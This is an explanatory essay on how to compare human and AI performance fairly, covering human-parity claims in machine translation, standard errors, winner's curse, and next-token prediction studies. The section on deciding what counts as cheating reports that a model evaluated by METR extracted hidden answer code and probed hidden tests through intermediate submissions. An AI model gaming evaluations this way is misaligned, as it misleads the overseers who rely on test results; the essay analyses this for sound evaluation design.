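In a dispute over machine translation, the conditions under which the judges worked mattered most. No program can compute the correct translation of a news article, so people have to rate the results. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. Bilingual online workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100.

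Hassan and colleagues defined "human parity" as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of the machine's translations and those of the human ones. They added that parity did not mean the system was better than people or free of mistakes, and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects. Under this definition, a small study is more likely to find parity than a large one, because it is less likely to detect a real difference.

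Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators whether they preferred human or machine translations from the same data. The translators judged both isolated sentences and complete articles. The table shows which version they thought conveyed the meaning better, using exact percentages from a follow-up by Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*.

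| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference on single sentences could easily be due to chance, but the preference for the human versions of whole articles was statistically significant. One article about a new app shows why context matters. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one of those sentences may not notice anything wrong.

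The 2018 study also used different judges and a different rating method from Microsoft's, so it was not an exact repeat. However, its single-sentence test matched Microsoft's result, so the change of judges is unlikely to explain why its conclusion differed. When the translators saw only the English and judged how well it read, they preferred the human translations of both sentences and articles.

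The 2020 follow-up found two other features of the original test that had favored the machine translations. One was the choice of raters, because professional translators saw a larger gap between the human and machine versions than machine-translation researchers did. The other was that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and translated sentences tend to be simpler than original Chinese and therefore easier to translate.

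Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, while human translators can use the rest of the article. Whether that is unfair to the machine depends on the comparison's purpose. A newspaper that wants to publish in English should judge whole articles. A researcher who wants to know whether the system can translate a sentence as well as a person would have to give the translators isolated sentences too. The system is long out of date, and current models can read a whole article at once.

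### Normal use or equal resources

Researchers comparing a person with a model can reasonably ask which does better under their usual conditions, or which does better when both have the same resources. People who disagree about whether a comparison is fair are often answering different questions.

In an online debate about a game in which models beat people at predicting the next token of a text, a critic objected that the two sides had not done the same task. The model received the text directly, while people had to read it on a screen, get used to an unfamiliar game and answer with a mouse. A defender replied that calculators don't have to read or hear numbers either, and people still use them even though they would lose a contest that required eyesight.

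The calculator argument works well for normal use. Someone who needs to multiply 48 by 73 can type in the numbers, and the calculator will be faster and more reliable than almost anyone. The defender sensibly added that the convenient input must still let the system handle the range of cases people want to use it for. A program that had memorised one book could predict that book perfectly but would be useless for any other text.

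A calculator's advantage over a person at arithmetic is less clear when both have equal resources. If the person may use a calculator too, the contest is a draw. If the calculator has to read a printed sum through a camera and write the answer with a robotic arm, it will lose, but the test will have measured the camera and arm rather than arithmetic. Equal conditions are useful only when they remove differences that are irrelevant to the ability being measured, and they make the comparison worse when they add an irrelevant burden to one side.

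The critic also pointed out that people care about next-token prediction only because it might indicate how well someone reads or writes, and a good proofreader could do terribly at an unfamiliar prediction game. The calculator argument doesn't address this objection, because people want sums for their own sake. Invented tasks are like the prediction game, since nobody needs a translation from a language that a program made up. When a score matters only as evidence of a wider ability, an irrelevant handicap makes it worse evidence, even if the model would win under normal conditions.

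"Equal resources" also needs a definition, because resources can include training. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had played more than 100 million games against itself. Buckner cites an estimate that Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. With equal experience, AlphaGo might well have lost. Buckner replies to such comparisons that people also learn from more examples than common sense suggests, which would narrow the gap but hardly close it. Few researchers can equalise a lifetime of learning, so most claims about equal resources should be limited to resources used during the test.

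### A protocol for both questions

Suppose a program generates small artificial languages. Each puzzle contains 20 sentences with their translations and one new sentence to translate. Researchers prepare 100 puzzles and recruit people who have practised until their scores levelled off. They randomly assign each person to one of two sets of conditions and test the model under both, starting a new session for every puzzle.

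| Condition | As normally used | With equal resources |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The wording that worked best for each side in a pilot | The same wording |
| Worked examples | As many as each side finds useful | The same three solved puzzles |
| Feedback | None during the test | None during the test |
| Input format | Whatever suits each side | The same text, with all 20 sentences visible throughout |
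| Time | Up to an hour for people and the usual limit for the model | Six minutes for people and computation of equal cost for the model |
| Notes | Anything each side normally uses | Paper for people and written working for the model |
| Tools | A computer without AI for people and the usual software for the model | None |
| Attempts | One final answer, after any amount of checking | One final answer |
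| Cost | Recorded and reported | At most $2 per puzzle for each side |

The $2 limit assumes that people earn $20 an hour, so six minutes of their time costs $2. Researchers could give both sides equal time instead, but that would usually favour the model, which can write much faster than a person. No exchange rate between human time and computation is obviously correct, and both wages and computing prices change. Repeating the test at several budgets and plotting each side's score against its cost would be more informative, because the model might lead at 20 cents per puzzle and trail at $5.

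If the model wins under normal use but loses with equal resources, researchers can change one condition at a time to find out why. For example, they might let the model run programs while keeping everything else equal. If it then overtakes people, its advantage comes from using the tool, and the next step is to give people the tool as well.

### Deciding what counts as cheating

Researchers also need to write a rule about cheating for both sets of conditions before they see the results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had serious trouble with cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was estimating the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It is not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges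 on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

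| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. The resulting 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the one above 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

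Leaving out the cheating attempts can also distort the result. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 20. It scores 60 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if cheating counts as success and 75 percent if the researchers drop the tasks it cheated on. If people scored 70 percent, the model would beat them under the last two rules but not the first. Dropping the tasks also makes the test easier if the model cheats mainly on hard ones. When METR dropped cheating attempts, it lost all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

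Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable way to measure how often a model completes a task within the rules, but it may underestimate what the model could have done. A model that cheats, like a student who copies the answers, may or may not have been able to solve the problem. The wording of the task also matters, because METR believes that prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

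Researchers should therefore tell both people and models what they may not do, record how they reach their answers, and have reviewers apply the same written definition of cheating to everyone. They also need to state how cheating will affect scores. Excluding people who used a chatbot but giving the model zero whenever it cheats treats the two differently. With a generated benchmark, researchers can fix the bug that made cheating possible, then produce new questions of the same difficulty to find out whether the model can solve them without cheating.

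## Deciding whether the difference is real

Even if the conditions match and nobody cheats, luck affects both human and model scores. Suppose researchers generate 400 questions about invented languages and randomly split them into eight sets of 50. Forty people each answer one set, with five people per set, and average 72 percent. Their scores have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 12 points. The model answers all 400 questions once and scores 85 percent.

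The model leads the average person by 13 points on this test. But calling it superhuman is also a claim about people who didn't take the test and questions the generator hasn't produced. So the researchers need to know how much the lead might change with other people and other questions.

### What to estimate

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published by the US standards institute NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. For most benchmarks that population is hypothetical, but for a synthetic benchmark it is every question the generator can produce. A player's true score is their average over that whole population. Each of the five senses of "superhuman" then corresponds to a different quantity.

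| The model is better than | Quantity to estimate | Design |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | Model's true score minus the average true score in a stated population | A random sample of that population |
| Trained experts | The same difference for experts, or the share of experts with a lower true score | A sample of experts with known training |
| The best person | Model's true score minus the best person's | A long second test for the top scorers, with new questions |
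| A group | Model's true score minus the average score of groups of a stated size | A fixed voting rule, with every member answering every question |
| Its training sources | Model's true score minus that of its best source | A long test for every source |

The model and the people should answer the same questions in every design, so that neither side gets an easier set. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms. It mentions that matching the best person tested would be a stronger criterion, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

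### Questions and people are both samples

A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a score *p* on *n* independent questions, each marked right or wrong. The model scored 85% on 400 questions, so its standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400), or 1.8 percentage points, and its true score is probably within about 3.5 points of 85%.

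The standard error formula accounts for random variation both in the questions the generator produces and in the model's answers, which can differ each time it is asked the same question. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the variation from the answers. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four answers per question halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but even unlimited answers would reduce it by only two thirds.

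The standard error of 1.8 points would be too small if the questions came in related groups. Suppose the 400 questions cover 40 languages, with ten sentences in each. A model that misunderstands one language may get all ten wrong. If results within a language have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises to 3.0 points. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

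Prompt wording adds uncertainty. If equally reasonable wordings typically move the model's score by 2 points, the score's standard error under a randomly chosen wording is about 2.7 points instead of 1.8.

The standard error of the human average is 12/√40, or 1.9 points. A researcher who treated the 2,000 human answers as independent, as if 2,000 different people had answered one question each, would get only 1.0 points.

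Psychologists used to make the corresponding mistake with their questions. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised studies of language and memory for treating their participants, but not their words, as a sample from a larger population. If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the experimenter may have picked easy nouns, and testing a thousand more people on the same words wouldn't reveal this. Clark called the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) write in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that his critique profoundly changed how researchers analysed such studies.

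In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated tests that treat only the people or only the words as a sample. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have. At the usual 5 percent threshold, that means finding a difference in at least half of the studies where none exists.

Studies of language models can overlook the uncertainty that comes from the choice of human participants. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models predict individual people's reasoning, notes that the variation between a model's runs does not include this uncertainty. Its researchers recalculated their results many times with random resamples of their 54 participants. On one task the models remained clearly below the human reference score, but on the other the ranges overlapped and the researchers claimed no difference.

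A crossed mixed model can handle all these sources of error together. This statistical model estimates how much people differ in ability, how much questions differ in difficulty, and how large the language model's advantage is. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) uses one to compare people with language models at forming the plurals of invented words. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes a procedure that counts each independent session with a language model as one unit, however many answers it contains. The analysis should also let the language model's advantage vary from question to question, because some questions may suit language models better than people.

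In the example, combining the two standard errors as if they were independent gives √(1.8² + 1.9²), or 2.6 points. The model therefore leads the average person by 13 points, give or take about 5, and luck is very unlikely to explain the whole lead.

Comparing the model and the people question by question usually gives a more precise answer, because a hard question lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models has to differ by 11 points before an ordinary comparison can distinguish them. Pairing the results by question and averaging repeated answers reduces that to 2 to 4 points. People can't supply the repeated answers, since they remember the question.

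Giving each of the forty people 500 questions instead of 50 would lower the standard error of the human average only from 1.9 to 1.6 points, while testing 160 people on 50 questions each would halve it to about 0.95.

### How many people the model beats

The average human score is of little use for estimating how many people are better than the model. We also need the spread of people's true scores, which is smaller than the spread of their test scores because some people got lucky or unlucky sets of questions.

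Someone with a true score of 72 percent won't get exactly 72 percent on every set of 50 questions. The standard error formula gives a typical deviation of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50), or about 6.3 points. Variances add, so subtracting this noise from the observed spread leaves the spread of true scores:

√(12² − 6.3²) ≈ 10.2 points

The model's 85 percent is 13 points above the human average, or 1.27 times the true spread. If true scores follow a normal distribution, the model is at about the 90th percentile. The uncorrected spread of 12 points would put it at the 86th. About six of the forty people should score above 85 percent on the test, but only about four should have true scores that high.

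This percentile is much less certain than the lead over the average, because it also depends on the estimated spread. Allowing for errors in both averages and in the spread, the model could plausibly be anywhere from the 74th percentile to the 97th, which means that between about one person in thirty and one in four would be better than it. The study is still strong evidence that the model beats the average person.

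### Why the top human score is too high

The highest of forty draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. If forty people's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 72 percent and a standard deviation of 12 points, the top person should score about 72 + 2.16 × 12, or 98 percent. This score overstates their ability, since the top scorer is likely to have had good luck as well as high ability.

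To correct for luck, we can move the score towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. True differences account for 10.2²/12², or 72 percent, of the variance in people's scores, so we keep 72 percent of the top scorer's lead:

72 + 0.72 × (98 − 72) ≈ 91 percent

The top scorer's estimated true score is still 6 points above the model's. That estimate has an error of about 5 points. Allowing for the model's error as well, the chance that this person is really better than the model is roughly five in six. Someone else who had a less lucky set may have the highest true score.

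These calculations assume a normal distribution, which has no upper limit and so implies that the top score would exceed 100 percent in about a third of such studies. They also assume the same noise for everyone, although the score of a person with a true score of 91 percent typically varies by only 4 points on 50 questions. A beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100 percent, avoids both problems. With the same mean and spread, it puts the expected top score at 93 or 94 percent and the top scorer's estimated true score at about 88 percent. The language model stays near the 90th percentile, but its gap to the top scorer falls by half. Claims about the best person depend much more on the shape of the distribution than claims about the average do.

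*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes 46 people who each played 100 rounds of a game in which guessing wins 25 percent of the time. Their success rates ranged from about 37 to 77 percent, overlapping with those of the best models. If every player had the same true success rate of about 60 percent, luck alone would have spread their scores over about 22 percentage points. The actual range was 40 points, so some players were much better than others, but 77 percent probably still overestimates the best player's ability.

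If researchers chose the model because it topped a leaderboard, its score needs the same correction. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this selection bias the winner's curse. Among 173 models tested on SWE-bench Verified, they lowered the top two models' scores from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than this correction. The correction is much smaller than the 7 points in the example, partly because each model answered 500 questions, while each person in the example answered only 50.

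A second test is more reliable than shrinkage. The researchers can give the five highest-scoring people 200 new questions each and count only the new answers. The highest of the five new scores will still be a little too high, but at a true score of 91 percent the noise falls from 4 points to 2.

### Votes and repeated answers

Each question in the example has answers from five people, so the researchers could also report a majority vote. If the questions have two possible answers and every person has a 72 percent chance of answering each one correctly, the majority of five will be right 86 percent of the time. The model would then be one percentage point behind the majority vote, although nobody's ability has changed.

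Shared mistakes can halve that gain. Suppose each person has an 85 percent chance of answering correctly on four fifths of the questions and a 20 percent chance on the rest. The individual average is still 72 percent, but the vote is right only 79 percent of the time, because a majority usually gets the hard questions wrong.

A model can answer each question five times and submit the majority answer. If each answer independently has an 85 percent chance of being right, the majority answer will be right 97 percent of the time. Voting won't help if the model always fails the same 15 percent of questions. Wang points out that averaging a model's scores over repeated answers leaves its expected score unchanged, while voting can change it. Voting therefore creates a different system, rather than measuring the same one more precisely as averaging does.

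Researchers can reasonably compare one human answer with one model answer, or a vote among humans with a vote among model answers, as long as they say which they did and don't mix the two. SuperGLUE's human scores do mix them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a short justification whenever the human summary figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's.

### Choosing the best prompt afterwards

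Suppose the researchers try ten prompts on the 400 questions and report the best result. If the model's true score is 85 percent with every prompt and the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average almost 88 percent. That moves the model from the 90th percentile to the 94th without any improvement. The gain would be smaller in practice, because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions and their errors are correlated. Repeating the test with a single prompt and keeping the best run creates the same kind of bias.

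*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt and evaluating it on the same data biases the result. This can happen even if the model learns nothing from the questions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect with eleven openly available models on mathematics and law questions. Software searched for good prompts and produced a shortlist. The highest score from the shortlist averaged 1 to 3 points above a common reference. Some of that gap comes from the reference being a weighted average over the whole shortlist, rather than from luck.

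*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) isolates the effect of luck better. A model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the researchers compared the winning version's apparent gain with its gain on separate questions. In nine settings with 8 to 256 questions, the gain on separate questions was smaller than the apparent gain by about as much as a statistical model of the noise predicted.

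The solution is to choose the prompt on the pilot questions and measure the final score only on fresh ones.

### What to register in advance

Researchers can prevent much of this bias by publishing a dated plan before the test. The plan should specify the human reference, the quantity to estimate and how large a lead would count as superhuman. It should give the numbers of people and questions, the exact prompt and model settings, the number of answers per question and the rule for combining them. It should also describe the statistical analysis and the rules for handling refusals, answers in the wrong format and the exclusion of participants.

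If a study includes several comparisons, the plan should identify the main one. Comparing four models with five human references makes 20 comparisons, and a 5 percent false-alarm rate will produce one apparent success on average even if no real differences exist.

The plan should also show that the study is large enough. Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 2.6 points, the example study can reliably detect a lead of about 7 points over the average person, but not a lead of 3 points. In one of Miller's examples, reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions.

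### Comparing scores without an answer key

All these calculations require known correct answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* shows how researchers can sometimes demonstrate, without such answers, that a model beats the average person. The method applies when several people have labelled the same items and each item has one correct label that nobody knows.

1. Measure how often pairs of people agree. Two people who are both right must agree, so their agreement limits how accurate they can be. If two equally accurate people agree on 64 percent of items, and being right on an item makes neither less likely to be right than usual, each can be right on at most √0.64, or 80 percent. For a larger group, the limit on average accuracy is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs.
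2. Combine the human labels, for example by majority vote, and measure how often the model matches the result. When the combined label is wrong, the model must be more likely to give the correct label than to repeat that mistake. If this holds, the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its match with the combined labels.
3. Compare the two limits. If people can be right at most 80 percent of the time on average and the model must be right at least 83 percent of the time, the model is better than the average person.
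4. Allow for the limited number of items. The paper calculates a confidence score from the size of the gap and the number of items.

The strict version of the human limit also counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the limit higher and harder for a model to beat. The paper assumes that people tend to be right on the same items, but the strict version holds without this assumption. This is because the number of people who are right varies between items, and the average of its square is never less than the square of its average.

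The paper's confidence scores use an approximate version of the limit that leaves out each labeller's agreement with themselves, and this version can fail. If half the items are plants and half are animals, and one labeller knows only plants while the other knows only animals, they never agree. The approximate limit is then zero, although each labeller is right half the time.

To test the assumptions, the researchers made 100 images for each of two tasks with known answers: naming the most common colour and naming the most common shape. Ten online workers labelled each image, and both assumptions held. The researchers then applied the method to existing language benchmarks. One was SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. A model called SemBERT matched the combined labels on 91.9 percent of 10,000 items. The approximate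 human limit was 87.9 percent, which gave a confidence score of 99.99 percent. Using the strict limit of 90.4 percent instead lowers the score to about 70 percent.

Another task was to rate the sentiment of sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. The best model matched 59.1 percent of the combined labels, and the approximate human limit was 66 percent. This doesn't show that people were better, because both figures are only limits and either true accuracy could be higher. People may also disagree about sentiment because their tastes differ, in which case there is no single correct label.

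The assumption about the model fails most seriously when the model has learned people's mistakes. Suppose 30 percent of the items are misleading, and each person has a 40 percent chance of being right on those and a 90 percent chance on the rest. The average person is right 75 percent of the time. With two possible labels, pairs of people agree on 73 percent of items, so the human limit is 85 percent. A model that copies the majority vote of a large group matches the combined labels perfectly, so it counts as superhuman under the method. But the majority is wrong on every misleading item, so the model's true accuracy is 70 percent.

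The agreement figures can't show whether the model repeats the group's mistakes, so the paper recommends obtaining correct answers for a small set of items, where possible, to check this.

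## Next-token prediction as a test case

Predicting the next token is the standard example of a superhuman skill in language models. Models learn this task directly during pretraining. Testing it requires no human labels, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text.

The text is natural, however, so it lacks the controls of an invented domain. A correct guess may depend on grammar, on a fact about Elvis Presley or on having read the page before, and a designer can't change the rules to find out which. Nobody knows the best possible score either. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that four openly available models' predictions on web text were still improving after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off.

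### Guessing one token at a time

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known comparison with people, which also prompted the online argument about calculators. The researchers recruited 60 people from the staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and from a Facebook group, and paid them $30 an hour. A website showed each participant a random passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Participants entered their best guess at the next token, saw the correct one, and moved on to the next position.

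The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56 percent of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, the smallest model in this experiment, beat every player. Goldstein and colleagues had found a smaller gap on a podcast transcript, where the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28 percent of the time and GPT-2 was right 36 percent of the time.

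Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours. Their accuracy ranged from 26 to 32 percent, no better than that of the other players. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that people don't improve quickly with practice. That is probably right, but comparing each player's first guesses with their last would have tested learning better than an overall average, which mixes the two. We can learn little from the range itself, because luck alone typically moves a score on 500 guesses by about 2 points.

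### The handicap of unfamiliar tokens

Players had to predict tokens rather than the words they are used to reading. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and a player who expected a long word had to guess whether the next token was the whole word or only its first few letters. The website rejected strings that weren't tokens, but a player could still enter a valid token that was the wrong piece of the right word. Players also couldn't enter line breaks and some other invisible tokens, so the researchers left these out of the scores, which excluded 6.3 percent of the questions.

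In the revised paper, published in a journal in 2024, Shlegeris and colleagues checked the effect of this handicap by keeping only tokens that were complete words, about 62 percent of the total. The gap between people and models became considerably smaller. Unfamiliar tokens may explain the change, but the filter also removed many rare names, because tokenizers tend to split them. Models know far more about rare names than people do, so removing them would have narrowed the gap even if every player had understood the tokens.

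A second check tested whether memorisation had raised the models' accuracy. GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J were trained on the Pile, a text collection that may contain some of the pages used in the game. If memorisation had helped, they should have scored higher on passages from the Pile's training portion than on passages held back from training. GPT-J scored 57.9 percent on the training passages and 58.0 percent on the held-back ones, and the two GPT-Neo models showed equally small differences. All three had lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty explained below, on the training passages, but the estimates for the held-back passages were too imprecise to establish a real difference. The researchers did not run this check on GPT-3.

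These additions made the paper's main claim more cautious. In the first version, Shlegeris and colleagues said that people were consistently worse than a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In the revised abstract, they instead make this comparison with GPT-2-large and a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. In the discussion, they still rank people below GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), but acknowledge that some people might beat models of these sizes with enough practice.

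### Recovering probabilities from comparisons

Accuracy measures only how often a model's top guess is correct, whereas the pretraining loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct token. Researchers often report this loss as perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of 3 bits, the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

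A model provides its probabilities automatically, but nobody can write down 50,000 of them for every position. Asking a person only for the probability of the correct token would give the answer away. Shlegeris and colleagues instead asked people to compare two tokens at a time. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability a person gives to token *x*, and let *y* be the correct token. Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1,

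*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ [*h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)]

where the sum covers every token, including *y*. Suppose there are only three tokens, and a person gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.3 and 0.2. The ratios are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 2, and 1/2 is the probability we wanted.

With the full vocabulary, this would take 50,000 comparisons for every position, most of them with absurd alternatives. The researchers used importance sampling to reduce the number. GPT-2 small draws a few plausible tokens, and the estimator divides each token's ratio by *g*(*x*), the probability with which GPT-2 small draws it. This division offsets the more frequent drawing of likely tokens, so the average approaches the full sum as the number of draws grows. If GPT-2 small gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the weighted ratios are 2.5, 1.5 and 2, and their long-run average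 is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 2, as before.

The final version also multiplies each term by *g*(*y*):

human loss − GPT-2 small's loss ≈ average over positions of log₂ { average over draws of [*g*(*y*) / *g*(*x*)] × [*h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*)] }

When a person agrees exactly with GPT-2 small, every term in the inner average is 1 and the difference is zero. This makes the estimate less noisy as long as people and the model roughly agree. Adding GPT-2 small's known loss then gives the human loss.

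### Rewarding honest answers

In this second game, 54 people saw passages of up to 120 tokens, each with two possible next tokens, the real one and one sampled from GPT-2 small. The players estimated the probability that a given token was the real one, choosing from 11 options between 1 and 99 percent. The analysis used 1,640 comparisons covering 120 positions.

Rewarding players for accuracy in the ordinary way would have produced answers the estimator couldn't use. Suppose a player gives "the" a probability of 0.3 and "a" a probability of 0.1. For the estimator to work, the player must answer 75 percent for "the", since 0.3 is three times 0.1. But if the player thinks GPT-2 small, which generates the decoy, has the same probabilities, the chance that "the" is real and "a" is the decoy is 0.3 × 0.1, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.3. These are equal, so the player's best answer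 would be 50 percent for this pair and every other pair.

The researchers therefore weighted the reward. For tokens *u* and *v*, a player who gives *u* a probability of *p* earns *g*(*u*) log *p* if *u* is real and *g*(*v*) log(1 − *p*) if *v* is real. The expected reward is then proportional to

*g*(*u*) *g*(*v*) [*h*(*u*) log *p* + *h*(*v*) log(1 − *p*)]

The factor in front doesn't affect which answer is best, so the player's beliefs about GPT-2 small no longer matter. The best answer is *h*(*u*) / (*h*(*u*) + *h*(*v*)), or 75 percent in the example. This works only if players respond to the reward as intended, and some found the scoring hard to understand.

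### How far to trust the human perplexity

People had a higher estimated perplexity than the language models when the researchers measured both with the same estimator. The paper plots the estimates without listing their values, but describes the differences as much larger than 0.5 bits (a factor of about 1.4 in perplexity). People still did worse when the researchers repeatedly recalculated the result, each time leaving out a random half of the participants, and when they kept only the 84 positions where the correct token was a word.

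The estimator favours people because it tends to understate their loss. A few rarely drawn tokens can contribute a large part of the sum, and a small sample usually misses them. In tests on two language models whose true loss was known, the error reached about 0.5 bits with 40 draws per position. The estimates for people used only about ten draws, so their error could be larger.

Another error probably makes the estimated human loss too high. The method combines comparisons made by different people as if they all assigned the same probabilities. Suppose one person would give the correct token a probability of 0.5 and another, who knows less about the subject, would give it 0.02. Their losses are 1 bit and 5.6 bits, an average of 3.3 bits. With unlimited draws, the estimator would instead average the inverses of their probabilities, 2 and 50, and give a loss of log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

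Overcautious answers also raise the measured loss. Suppose GPT-2 small gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and a decoy 0.01. A player with the same beliefs should give the decoy about 2 percent, so its term in the inner average is 1. If the player says 10 percent, the term becomes 5.6. One such answer among ten adds about half a bit to the loss at that position if the other nine are perfect.

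Shlegeris and colleagues accept that human perplexity is high partly because people struggle to state probabilities, and not only because they struggle to predict text. They also rounded the models' answers to the 11 options available to people. Coarser rounding raised the models' perplexity significantly but barely changed people's, which suggests the finer options had added little to the human answers. The experiment is good evidence that people do badly at this game, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for human perplexity.

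### Earlier estimates and the figure of 12

In a study published in 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess letters in English text. In one example from *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014), the player guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon estimated the entropy of English, its average unpredictability, at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Thomas Cover and Roger King later had people bet on the next letter and estimated 1.25 to 1.35 bits, according to *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009). If a token averages 4.5 characters, Shannon's range corresponds to a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token, and Cover and King's to about 50 to 70.

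Shannon wanted to know how predictable English is to an ideal predictor, and he used people as a stand-in for one. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that his participants only had to guess the most likely letter, while a language model has to estimate probabilities. His estimated range for that predictability is therefore an uncertain guide to human performance on a model's training task.

A much-repeated claim puts human perplexity at 12, which would have made people better than GPT-3. The figure comes from *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017), which based it on ratings of sentences, without asking anyone to predict words. Two dozen language models completed newspaper sentences from their first eight words, and 288 people rated how human the results looked. Each model's score was the number of "clearly human"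 ratings divided by the number of "clearly unhuman" ones. The best model, with a perplexity of 33.6, scored 3.51, while the original sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to the models' scores and perplexities and extended it to a score of 7.95, which gave a perplexity of 12.

Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure mainly because the curve extends so far beyond the data. The figure also depends on the assumption that people must predict as well as a model that writes equally well. GPT-2 small is a counterexample, since it writes less coherently than people but still beat them at prediction. Someone can write well by finding one reasonable continuation, without being able to spread probability accurately over all of them.

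Shen and colleagues noted that Shannon's lower bound also gives a perplexity of about 12 per word. But that bound applies to an ideal predictor, and his upper bound of 1.3 bits gives about 140 by the same calculation. Steve Omohundro then compared the 12 with GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 in a presentation. *Where is human level on text prediction* notes that the two numbers come from different collections of text.

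### How clean the comparison was

Shlegeris and colleagues met several conditions that other comparisons miss. People and models worked on the same text, no labeller supplied the answers, and in the second experiment the estimator's faults affected people and models alike. The 27-point gap in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance. Every player scored below even GPT-Neo-125M, so the result holds for the best person tested as well as the average one.

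The human side of the comparison was weaker. The 60 players did not represent any stated population, and next-token prediction has no experts to recruit. The busiest players got through about 100 tokens an hour. At that pace, practicing on a million tokens would take 10,000 hours, and models train on billions. The token format suited the models, and so did the subject matter. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that their advantage may come partly from storing more general knowledge than people can.

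The study therefore supports the claim that language models predict web text, token by token, better than people with at most a few hours' practice. Their lead on complete words is less certain because it was much smaller and the filter itself affected the comparison.

### Newer comparisons

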